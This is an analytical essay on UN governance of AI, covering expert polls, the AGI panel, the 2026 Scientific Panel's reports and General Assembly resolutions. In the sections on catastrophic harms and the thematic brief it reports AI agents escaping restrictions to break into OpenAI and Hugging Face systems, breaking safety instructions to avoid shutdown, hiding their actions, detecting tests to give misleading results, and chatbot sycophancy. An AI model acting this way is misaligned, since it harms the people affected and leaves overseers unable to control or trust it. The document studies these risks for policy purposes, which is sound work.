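Loss of control falls under "unintended autonomous actions", which ranked second from bottom. But respondents outside the Western group were more worried about it than those inside, and the gap was almost the largest in the poll. The averages for Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America were all close to 3.3. This counts against the view that loss of control is a preoccupation of rich countries, although respondents in all regions ranked it low.

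African and Latin American respondents were the most concerned about AI in armed conflict, with average ratings above 4.4. Women rated all 14 harms higher than men did, with the widest gap on human rights violations (4.12 against 3.49). On the poll's open question about who was most at risk, 46 of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer named the global South and 43 named marginalised communities.

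Staff recruited respondents through networks and referrals, so the percentages describe people known to the UN and its contacts, not AI experts in general. Even in a random sample of this size, chance would often produce gaps of 0.1 between the two halves. The gap on autonomous actions, about a third of a point, is roughly two and a half times the standard error, which is suggestive evidence of a real difference. The Eastern European averages are very weak evidence because they come from only 13 respondents.

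The 18-month horizon is a bigger problem for using the poll as evidence against existential risk. A researcher who put the chance of extinction by 2050 at one in ten could consistently answer "not concerned" about the period to November 2025. The poll also contained no mention of extinction. Slides by The Millennium Project (2025), a futures research organisation, cite a survey in which half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct because they could not control AI. The two results are compatible because the questions were so different.

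The members said they had based the list of harms on their classification by vulnerability, but six of the 14 items sort harms by who causes them and whether they do so intentionally. Poll respondents could express concern about loss of control because the list departed from the vulnerability method.

### Seven recommendations and the harms they answer

The Advisory Body organised its recommendations more around gaps in governance than around particular harms, but most can be matched to a problem.

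| Recommendation | Problem it answers |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Governments know much less about AI than the companies that build it |
| Twice-yearly policy dialogue | 118 countries are party to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN, and countries may compete by weakening rules on safety and rights |
| AI standards exchange | Terms such as "safety" and "fairness" have no agreed definition |
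| Capacity development network | Officials and researchers in many countries lack training, data and computing power |
| Global fund for AI | Some of these countries cannot pay for what they lack |
| Global AI data framework | Misuse of data, and biased systems where data on a language or culture are missing |
| AI office in the Secretariat | UN agencies work on AI separately and without a common strategy |

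The members proposed the most practical help for the AI divide. They reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. They estimated that a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide" would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. Much of this is development language by the test used here, but it overlaps with human security where the members warned of lost jobs or biased systems.

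The recommendations match the poll only loosely. Damage to information ranked first but has no recommendation of its own, although the members discussed labelling and content authentication elsewhere. On armed conflict, which ranked second, they urged governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and they wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses. Concern about inequality, which ranked third, motivated at least three recommendations. Loss of control, like damage to information, has no recommendation of its own. The nearest measures are the panel's special reports on new risks, voluntary sharing of serious incidents at the dialogue, and early work by the AI office on risk thresholds.

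The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records.

### Why the Body did not recommend an agency

The members discussed at length the international AI agency that Guterres favoured, but decided not to recommend it yet. They wrote that they had not heard a convincing case in their consultations for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments were reluctant to create an expensive new organisation. Some of those consulted also pointed out that an agency cannot enforce obligations that no treaty contains. The members preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

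The members doubted the comparison with nuclear energy in particular. The IAEA helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, and in return they accept checks that they are not building weapons. These checks are possible because nuclear programmes need specific materials, governments control most of those materials, and the weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. The members thought that none of this held for AI. Their argument is fair for AI in general but weaker for frontier AI, because training the most capable models takes very large data centres. The members themselves noted that the cost of the most advanced systems was rising even as any given system became cheaper.

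This discussion is also where the members came closest to the existential risk framing. They named three developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said no AI system yet showed

They admitted that a response might come too late if governments waited for such a threat to emerge. They proposed a "watching brief", in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question and the dialogue would become a place to report incidents.

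Monitoring gives governments more time to respond only if someone acts on the warning. The members left governments to decide whether to act and did not say who would declare that a threshold had been crossed. As an example of how controls on a technology can grow over time, they cited chemical weapons, where almost a century passed between the Hague Convention of 1899 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

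### The 2025 report on artificial general intelligence

In May 2025 another group of experts put loss of control at the centre of its advice. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, made up of former Assembly presidents, had convened this panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Jerome Glenn, who heads The Millennium Project, chaired it. In slides from a later briefing, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he describes early AGI as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence across diverse cognitive tasks. The panel's members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both prominent for their warnings about loss of control, and Tallinn, who had served on the Advisory Body. The panel released its report on 28 May, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

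The panel agreed that developers might well build AGI within five years. The Millennium Project supports this by citing "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it. It also cites investment about ten times that of the Manhattan Project and notes that the leading AI companies all have AGI as their main goal.

The panel's list of dangers has an explicit heading for existential risk. The other headings are irreversible loss of human oversight, weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, extreme concentration of power, and the loss of benefits that well-governed AGI could bring. The passage on power raises concerns typical of human security texts. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements on global governance* reproduces an extract in which the panel warns of mass unemployment,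 loss of privacy, and monopolies over intelligence and industrial production. The Advisory Body's work covers similar victims, but the panel attributes these harms to AGI, which did not yet exist.

The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures: a global observatory to give early warning, an international system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy, a UN framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN AGI agency. Even this panel did not ask governments to create an agency immediately. It differed from the Advisory Body mainly in wanting a treaty, which would create the legal obligations an agency would need.

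The AGI panel had much weaker formal standing than the Advisory Body, which answered to the Secretary-General under written terms of reference. The Council of Presidents is not a UN organ, its members no longer hold the office that brought them together, and no government has a duty to consider what it sends. The blogger dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords, but this overstates its power, since the Lords can vote on legislation. Press coverage blurred the distinction between the panel and the UN. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* credits the warning to the United Nations itself.

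The panel's access to the UN was largely informal. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) recounts that the panel's chair met members of the Council in September 2025 to discuss how to carry out the recommendations. The panel's report also came up at a Council dinner for the Assembly's new president, Annalena Baerbock, according to *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025). In May 2026 Glenn again briefed the Council, which had sponsored the work.

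### Criticisms and replies

The 17 researchers who wrote to the Advisory Body wanted an extended discussion of existential risk and a deep dive devoted to it. They also proposed a new guiding principle, adapted from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective prevention where AI threatens serious or irreversible damage. But none of the deep dives was about existential risk, and Global Partners Digital's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) notes that the principles stayed the same.

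The members' best defence for keeping to near-term risks is that all 39 of them needed to agree within a year on something governments might accept, under a brief that included development. Their stated reason, that this focus was "based on science", is less convincing. Much of their evidence on near-term risks came from a poll of experts, and expert opinion also supports taking extinction seriously. They could have asked respondents about a longer period.

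The same researchers thought the interim report too favourable to open AI models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can strip out the safeguards. Here the two framings do conflict, because a free model may be the only capable one that a hospital or university in a poor country can afford. In the final report, the Advisory Body acknowledged risks as well as benefits and suggested that the scientific panel work out degrees of openness. But it also wanted the global fund to support a repository of AI models, and it did not say how to choose between access and caution when a model is dangerous.

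Others found the proposals too weak. During the consultations some organisations had asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth", but the members proposed a small office and a set of meetings. In defence of the proposals, a weak body that includes every country can gain powers later, while a strong one that the leading AI countries refuse to join would control very little. This argument holds if dangerous capabilities arrive slowly, but is poor if the AGI panel's five-year estimate is right.

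The AGI panel's forecast can also be challenged because it relied partly on the aims and spending of AI companies, which have commercial reasons to say that AGI is near. The panel can answer that it said only that AGI might well arrive in that time, and that treaties take so long to negotiate that governments would need to start early even if the forecast were wrong by a decade.

A harder objection is that a treaty on AGI must define it, and inspectors cannot measure whether a system is "equal to human intelligence". Negotiators could instead set limits on computing power or on specific tested abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. These limits would cover dangerous systems whether or not anyone called them AGI.

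## The Scientific Panel's first findings in 2026

The scientific panel that the Advisory Body had recommended first met in March 2026. Guterres proposed its 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms starting on 12 February. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations.

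The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and US allies in Europe voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The other 72 UN members did not vote. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate and asked the organisation to return to core missions such as international peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

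Lovelace objected to the UN's role more than to any view of AI's dangers. The Panel's mandate is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, so it can't regulate anything. Her list of core missions also became awkward for her argument, because by September the Panel had described AI as a problem for human rights and, more tentatively, for collective security.

The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States and China, which dominate AI development, have two members each, as does Germany. Eight members come from African countries. Several members have spent their careers on harms to particular groups. For example, Sonia Livingstone of the United Kingdom studies children's lives online, and Vukosi Marivate of South Africa works on technology for African languages.

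The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, had already warned about loss of control as a member of the 2025 AGI panel. Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, has campaigned against online disinformation. Another member, the computer scientist Menna El-Assady, told UN News in *Putting humans at the centre* that the Panel would look beyond algorithms to "ensuring that humans are central to decision-making".

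### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The members wrote it in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report is nearly 60 pages long and covers seven subjects, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety, but leaves out military AI, which is beyond the Panel's mandate. As with the Advisory Body, the members reached broad consensus, and nobody had to endorse every point.

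The main text does not use the terms "human security", "existential risk" or "extinction", so the two framings can be identified only from its content. The Panel promised a "balanced" analysis, which it defined as one without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. This commitment concerns benefits and risks, and does not cover how to weigh harm to people whom AI is affecting now against harm to people whom it might affect later.

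### Present harms

The Panel's firmest findings concern children. It cited an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. It also cited the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, which assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Women and girls are the targets of 99% of deepfake videos, and the Panel warned that deepfakes aimed at women journalists can drive women out of public life.

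The main mental health concern is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users regardless of the facts. At least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and the Panel cited studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. It also described a case from testimony to the US Congress, in which a 14-year-old boy took his own life after a chatbot drew him into a fantasy relationship and failed to suggest that he seek help. The executive summary links sycophancy to "documented deaths", and the chapter on child safety mentions documented harm "including death". The Panel was more careful when it discussed the court cases, saying only that they allege a causal link.

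The Panel's report gives the example of Tigrinya, a language with 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and, in the sentence "You have been given intravenous antibiotics", antibiotics into insecticides. The Panel said that such errors can threaten lives, though it reported no deaths from them. It concluded that AI is not ready for high-stakes use in a language until someone has adapted and tested it for that language.

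People use more than 7,000 languages, and AI developers support only a small fraction of them. The Panel estimates that about 1,000 more already have the data and digital foundations to be included, which suggests that companies have had little reason to invest in them. The harm of leaving languages out fits the human security framing well, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment as a result has lost part of the health security that UNDP described in 1994.

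The Panel also broadened the AI divide to include control, since countries may gain access to AI and still lose practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local needs. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Much of this discussion is development language by the test in the first section. But the Tigrinya example shows how it can become human security language, because a country that cannot test a foreign model cannot protect its patients from that model's mistakes.

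Evidence on work is less clear. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The Panel did not predict mass unemployment, and inferred that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

### Catastrophic harms

The Panel used the word "catastrophic" sparingly. It wrote in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and it named malicious use and loss of control as the two main routes.

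The Panel's discussion of malicious use draws mostly on evidence from cybersecurity, where the evidence is strong. AI models have found serious flaws in software that experts had checked for decades. Developers of the Firefox browser, who had been fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of such models. An attacker could use the same ability to break into hospitals or power grids. The Panel also said that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

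On loss of control, the Panel wrote, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." Its chapter on governance uses slightly softer wording, that these methods "remain underdeveloped". The Panel added that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some can also recognise a test and produce misleading results, so a model that passes may still be dangerous.

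The two kinds of harm differ in which part of the claim the Panel was sure about.

| Harm | What the Panel stated as fact | What it put more cautiously |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes of children | Numbers are rising alarmingly | The total of 1.2 million victims is an estimate |
| Chatbots and mental health | Serious harm has occurred, including deaths | Lawsuits allege that chatbots' failures led to particular deaths |
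| Language exclusion | AI works badly or not at all in most languages | Medical mistranslations can threaten lives |
| AI divide | Two countries hold 90% of leading computing power | The gap may reinforce inequality |
| Biological misuse | AI lowers the expertise needed | The size of the danger is poorly understood |
| Loss of control | Reliable methods of keeping control are lacking | The outcome may be catastrophic |

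The Panel was certain that protection against loss of control is missing but uncertain whether disaster will follow. It could reasonably hold both views, just as an engineer can know that a bridge has no railings without knowing when somebody will fall off it. But a reader who notices only the unqualified statement about missing methods may mistake it for a forecast of disaster.

The main text gives far more space to present harms than to loss of control. Rights, disinformation, culture and children take up about nine of the 31 pages of findings, while the passages on loss of control add up to roughly one page. Malicious use falls in between because of a two-page case study on AI and software flaws. The executive summary, which is all that many officials will read, is more evenly split, with about 130 words on present harms followed by about 145 on future harms.

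The July report warns of catastrophic risk but does not adopt the existential risk framing. The Panel wrote that systems which might eventually outsmart humans would be harder to control and that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", but it did not say that humanity could permanently lose its future prospects.

In the report's most forceful sentence, the Panel wrote that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting should ensure that societies "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". This comes close to a demand, although the Panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy. It made a similar statement about chatbots, saying that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems.

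### The evidence dilemma

The Scientific Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in governing AI, citing an earlier international report on AI safety that Bengio had led. Governments that act early may write bad rules based on weak science, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may already be done.

The dilemma is worse for harms that have not yet happened. Sexual deepfakes hurt many people separately, so what investigators learn from current victims can help protect others. Waiting allows terrible harm, but a late law still does some good. A permanent loss of control could happen only once, so the first conclusive evidence would be the event itself, and there might be nobody able to act on it.

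A good safety record does not help much either. Suppose the chance of such an event is the same every year. After five years without one, a statistician could rule out, with 95% confidence, only yearly chances above about 45%. After ten years, the limit would be 26%. It would take almost 300 years without an event to show the yearly chance was below 1%. In practice the evidence is weaker still, because developers release more capable agents every few months and the chance is unlikely to stay the same. By comparison, researchers can learn how common sexual deepfakes are by surveying a few thousand children.

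Governments therefore have to rely on indirect evidence about loss of control, such as laboratory tests, near misses and theoretical arguments. The test results are getting harder to trust because models can recognise tests. Companies also design most safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the data that these companies choose to share.

The argument has limits, because anyone could use it to demand precautions against any disaster they could imagine, and precautions have drawbacks of their own. The Panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and listed ways of getting evidence sooner, including harder tests, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. These would be worth having even if fears about loss of control proved wrong, because they would also detect chatbots that endanger children.

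Some present harms raise the same dilemma because they build up slowly. AI toys may affect how small children develop emotionally, but by the time researchers can measure the effect, those children will have grown up. The Panel named seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and AI's effects on human autonomy. Only one, the misuse of chemical and biological technology, is mainly about catastrophe. Loss of control is not on the list, although the Panel did not estimate its probability. The evidence is therefore not always strong for present harms and weak for future ones.

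### The thematic brief on loss of control

The Assembly also allows the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to issue thematic briefs on single subjects between annual reports. The first, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, concerns a near miss between May and July 2026. AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research.

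The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief in unedited form on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. The members define loss of control to cover any autonomous AI system that people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop". In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long thought could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system outside the laboratory.

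The Panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Its more serious lesson was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. If that is right, better safeguards will not be enough, because future agents may understand them and plan around them.

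The incident adds to the July report, which had relied mainly on laboratory evidence for this kind of behaviour. But it is only one case, and an unusual one, because OpenAI was training and testing these agents on cybersecurity tasks. That made them better at breaking into systems than an agent that books flights would be. People also managed to stop them. The Panel called the incident a warning about "one possible route" to loss of control, and the evidence seems to support little more than that.

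The Panel declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. It also refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable, and said that stopping one incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. In a passage quoted in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), the Panel's brief says that some experts find "human marginalisation or extinction" plausible, others think them highly unlikely, and nobody has a reliable estimate. In 2024, the Advisory Body had similarly presented extinction as a fear held by others, but it did so in its closing reflections, while the Panel discussed extinction in its analysis of an actual event.

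The Panel also suggested that AI safety may be moving beyond corporate governance alone and becoming a question of "collective security". In UN usage, collective security means that states respond jointly to a threat to any one of them, mainly through the Security Council. The Panel reasoned that a local failure could spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a good argument for sharing incident reports, as airlines do, but it does not show a need for sanctions or force.

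The remedies discussed in the brief are also ordinary regulatory ones. The Panel made no recommendations but reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. Qinghua Lu, a member who works on AI engineering, said that "we are not starting from zero", though she thought existing practices might not be enough for more autonomous agents. In the terms used in the first section, the brief follows a risk logic but uses one phrase from the language of threats. Governments may well remember that phrase better than the reasoning, especially as Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the release.

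### Which briefs came first

In July the Scientific Panel listed subjects for future briefs, starting with child safety and the environment, followed by the effectiveness of governance instruments and AI in fields such as courts and financial markets. Loss of control was not on the list, although the Panel said that the list was incomplete and that it would respond to pressing issues as they arose. At the end of September, the brief on loss of control was the only one on the Panel's website.

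A serious incident had just occurred, the companies had published details, and leaders were about to meet, so the order of the Panel's subjects is not fair evidence that it cares more about runaway agents than about children. The order does show a weakness in choosing subjects as they arise. Sexual deepfakes of children accumulate every day, but no single event prompts a report on them, as a break-in that makes headlines does. This is almost exactly UNDP's 1994 distinction between loud and silent emergencies.

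During the Global Dialogue in July, governments, UN agencies, technology companies and charities launched a separate coalition on children's rights and AI, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). The coalition can coordinate action, but it cannot replace a scientific assessment by the Panel, which governments appointed to make one.

### Do the findings merge the two framings?

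The two framings overlap in parts of the July report. It treats bias, sycophancy, deception and loss of control as examples of one technical problem, alignment, which concerns AI behaviour that departs from human goals and values. On this view, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager and an agent that evades its operators may have related causes. Developers reward a system for something they can measure, such as users' approval or success at a task, and the system learns to get the reward in ways nobody wanted. Research on how to prevent this could therefore reduce both harms.

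Language also connects the two framings. Models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a safeguard that works in California may fail in East Africa. The Panel also said that poorer countries are more exposed to AI misuse because they have fewer means of responding to it. Malicious use that a rich country can manage could therefore be disastrous in a poor one.

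The two framings diverge over open models. The Advisory Body had asked the future scientific panel to work out degrees of openness, and the Scientific Panel began with a table of four types, from fully proprietary to fully open development. Outsiders have no control over a proprietary model and the most over an openly developed one. Developers are best able to prevent misuse of proprietary models, though still not well enough, and can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of the other three types. The Panel described both sides clearly but, like the Advisory Body, did not say how dangerous a model must be before its developer should keep it closed.

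The Panel mostly presented the framings side by side. It gave each of the seven subjects its own chapter in the report, and did not rank the harms or suggest how a government with a limited budget should divide its money. This made agreement among 40 people easier, and it arguably suits a body that must not prescribe policy. It also leaves the hardest task, weighing the harms against each other, to ministers, who know less about the evidence than the Panel does.

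Readers could find support for either framing in the report. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* put catastrophe in its headline, while Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* opened with inequality and the need for investment. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, emphasised displaced workers and dependent communities in a United Nations release. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page for its *Preliminary Report* gives a "central warning" that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, which is compatible with either framing.

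The same happened with the September brief. *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), by the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon, treats it as a matter of human rights. This extension is reasonable because people have no remedy against a harmful decision if nobody can control the system that made it.

### Criticism of the Panel's balance

The sharpest criticism of the brief comes from Tucker and colleagues, including Virginia Dignum, a former member of the Advisory Body. They ask why the Panel chose this incident first and why it treated the incident as a problem of AI agents at all. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that a harmful shortcut was the logical result of a fixed goal, few legitimate options and weakly enforced limits. They call this corporate misbehaviour and would respond with legal liability, which does not depend on contested claims about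 extinction.

The choice of words can shift blame. The Panel wrote that agents "willingly" took risks for the benefit of other agents, which makes them sound like people. Tucker and colleagues argue that a model's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible in its context and is not evidence of intentions.

The brief partly answers these points. It states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, and that this behaviour follows from deliberate corporate choices. The first lesson in the press release was also about neglected cybersecurity, which is a failure by companies. Part of the dispute is about words. When engineers call a system misaligned, they often mean what the critics describe, namely that it pursued the goal it was given in a way its makers did not intend. An AI intruder can do as much damage by following its training as by acting on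 intentions of its own.

Liability is the more important disagreement. The Panel discussed it but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. The last difficulty matters most for comparing the two framings. A court can make OpenAI pay for a break-in at Hugging Face, and the prospect of paying gives every developer a reason to be careful. But a court can't make a bankrupt company compensate millions of victims, and nobody could sue after an extinction. Liability therefore addresses the break-in, which actually occurred, much better than the harm the Panel feared might follow.

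In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) raises a related objection to the July report's definition of AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". He finds that it obscures the people who design and train these systems more than earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU's AI Act do. He notes that the Panel itself says elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

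Salvaggio makes a good case about the definition, which other UN bodies may copy without the rest of the report. He is less convincing about the report as a whole. The Panel put responsibility on people when it wrote that many decisions about safeguards and release are made inside private firms, and that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable".

### Criticism of its independence

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, examines the Panel's independence. Governments broadly agreed that technology companies should not influence it. Yet four of its 40 members work mainly for large US technology firms, some of which have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

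The four members from industry cannot outvote the other 36, and without them the Panel would know less about how companies build frontier AI. Members serve in a personal capacity and have formally promised not to take instructions from governments or anyone else, but this promise does not remove a financial interest. The Panel depends more deeply on companies for information. It complained that companies control what outsiders can learn about frontier models, and it needed disclosures from OpenAI and Hugging Face to write its brief.

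Independence from governments was more controversial. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the Panel's administration and a greater say in nominating experts, but rich countries strongly opposed any channel for political influence. The Panel now publishes its findings every year without approval from governments or the UN. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, works in cycles of six to seven years, and its member governments review drafts and approve the summaries line by line.

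This arrangement probably helped the Panel write frankly about loss of control, since any government with a veto over the text could have removed the passage. But it also means that no government has committed itself to the findings, so a minister can ignore them more easily than a climate summary that the minister's own officials accepted.

Thematic briefs are faster to produce than annual reports, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny. The Panel's most alarming document to date therefore went through its lighter process. The Assembly also left the rules of procedure vague, including how the Panel should set its working methods, and Tucker and colleagues complain of the Panel's "structural opacity". The Panel can fairly answer that a brief on a summer incident would have been of little use years later, and that it labelled the text unedited and promised updated versions.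 It has also said that the July report is a baseline for wider consultation with outside experts before the next annual report, due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

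## What General Assembly resolutions on civilian AI say and omit

The Scientific Panel can publish a warning without any government's approval, so the General Assembly's consensus resolutions are a better record of what states will accept together. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted four texts on civilian AI, all without a vote. Three deal only with AI, and none of these contains the terms "human security", "existential" or "catastrophic". In November 2026, governments failed to reach consensus on another text, introduced by Russia.

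### The US-led resolution of March 2024

The United States led the negotiations on resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted on 21 March 2024. The resolution had 123 co-sponsoring countries, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) lists most of the harms it covers in one long paragraph of the preamble. There, states recognised that improper or malicious AI could widen digital divides, reinforce inequality and bias, lead to discrimination, undermine the integrity of information and undercut human rights, including privacy. The list ends with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", the only wording that leaves much room for a catastrophe. Later in the resolution, states asked for research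 into AI's effects on jobs.

The resolution leaves most remedies for each government to choose, such as national rules, testing before release, channels for reporting incidents and labels for AI-generated content. The Assembly also asked for money and training for developing countries. It used much firmer language when it called on states, and "where applicable" on others such as companies, to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is close to the bans that the UN human rights office recommended in 2021.

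Nine civil society groups praised that line in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *UN*, and said that getting such messages across had been "an uphill battle". They were less satisfied with the paragraphs on the digital divide, which called for stronger partnerships but included no funding commitments.

The passages on discrimination, privacy and jobs fit the human security framing in content. They concern harm to individuals, especially vulnerable ones, and leave prevention mainly to governments. Much of the rest uses the language of development. Nothing in the resolution concerns existential risk. The drafters' examples of "human oversight" were reviewing automated decisions and compensating the people those decisions harm, rather than keeping control of very capable machines.

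The US representative used stronger language when she introduced the resolution. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* paraphrases her as noting "the many existential challenges" that AI posed. She added that people must govern the technology "rather than have it govern us". Her main example was AI-generated content in an election year, so she seems to have used "existential" as loosely as Guterres did later.

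### The China-led resolution of July 2024

China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reports that China held four rounds of consultations on its own text. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 July 2024 as resolution 78/311, with more than 140 sponsors and US support. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary and the American one "more general".

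The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) treats developing countries falling further behind as the main harm. Its remedy is capacity-building through training, finance, joint laboratories, and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms". The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular challenges developing countries face.

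The China-led resolution reuses the US-led resolution's sentence on improper and malicious AI but ends it after "could pose potential risks and challenges", omitting the list of harms that follows. It also keeps most of the American definition of good AI systems but leaves out "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" does not appear anywhere in the text. These omissions may reflect China's preferences, or only the narrower subject of a shorter resolution.

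Most of resolution 78/311 uses the language of development. In the brief exceptions, states encouraged one another to counteract racism and other forms of algorithmic bias, and to remove barriers facing groups such as children, Indigenous Peoples and people with disabilities. The request on bias counts as human security because of its content, which concerns a harm from which people need protection.

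### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a much broader agreement on international cooperation. Sweden and Zambia led the negotiations on the Compact. Its subjects include internet access, online safety and data as well as AI. On AI, governments decided to establish the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue.

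The Compact refers to new risks "for humanity", some of them not yet fully known. As in the existential risk framing, the risk is to humanity as a whole, but the Compact does not mention a permanent loss, so it does not meet the test for using that framing by content. Its passages on children's safety and violence against women online are closer to human security.

Near the beginning of the Pact, leaders did use the missing vocabulary, writing that the world faces "rising catastrophic and existential risks", but they did not apply the phrase to AI. So governments had no general objection to the word "existential", at least in a broad statement about the state of the world. Such a statement commits nobody to restrict a particular technology, whereas using the same word in a resolution on AI would lead people to ask what governments intend to do about the risk.

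### The 2025 resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue

The Assembly still had to decide how the two new bodies would work. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, the President of the Assembly submitted the resulting draft, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) is mostly about procedure. The only problems it names are digital divides and gaps in capacity. The Panel is to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", but the resolution does not specify which risks. The Dialogue's seven topics include safe AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open models. Its overall purpose is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and close the digital divides.

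The resolutions don't use either framing, but they don't rule them out. Loss of control could fit under safe AI or human oversight, and discrimination under human rights. The Panel later used this freedom to choose loss of control as the subject of its first thematic brief.

### The texts compared

The word counts cover the preamble and numbered paragraphs of the three resolutions devoted to AI, without titles and footnotes.

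| | 78/265 | 78/311 | Global Digital Compact | 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024, no vote | 1 July 2024, no vote | 22 September 2024, no vote | 26 August 2025, no vote |
| Led by | United States | China | Sweden and Zambia | Costa Rica and Spain |
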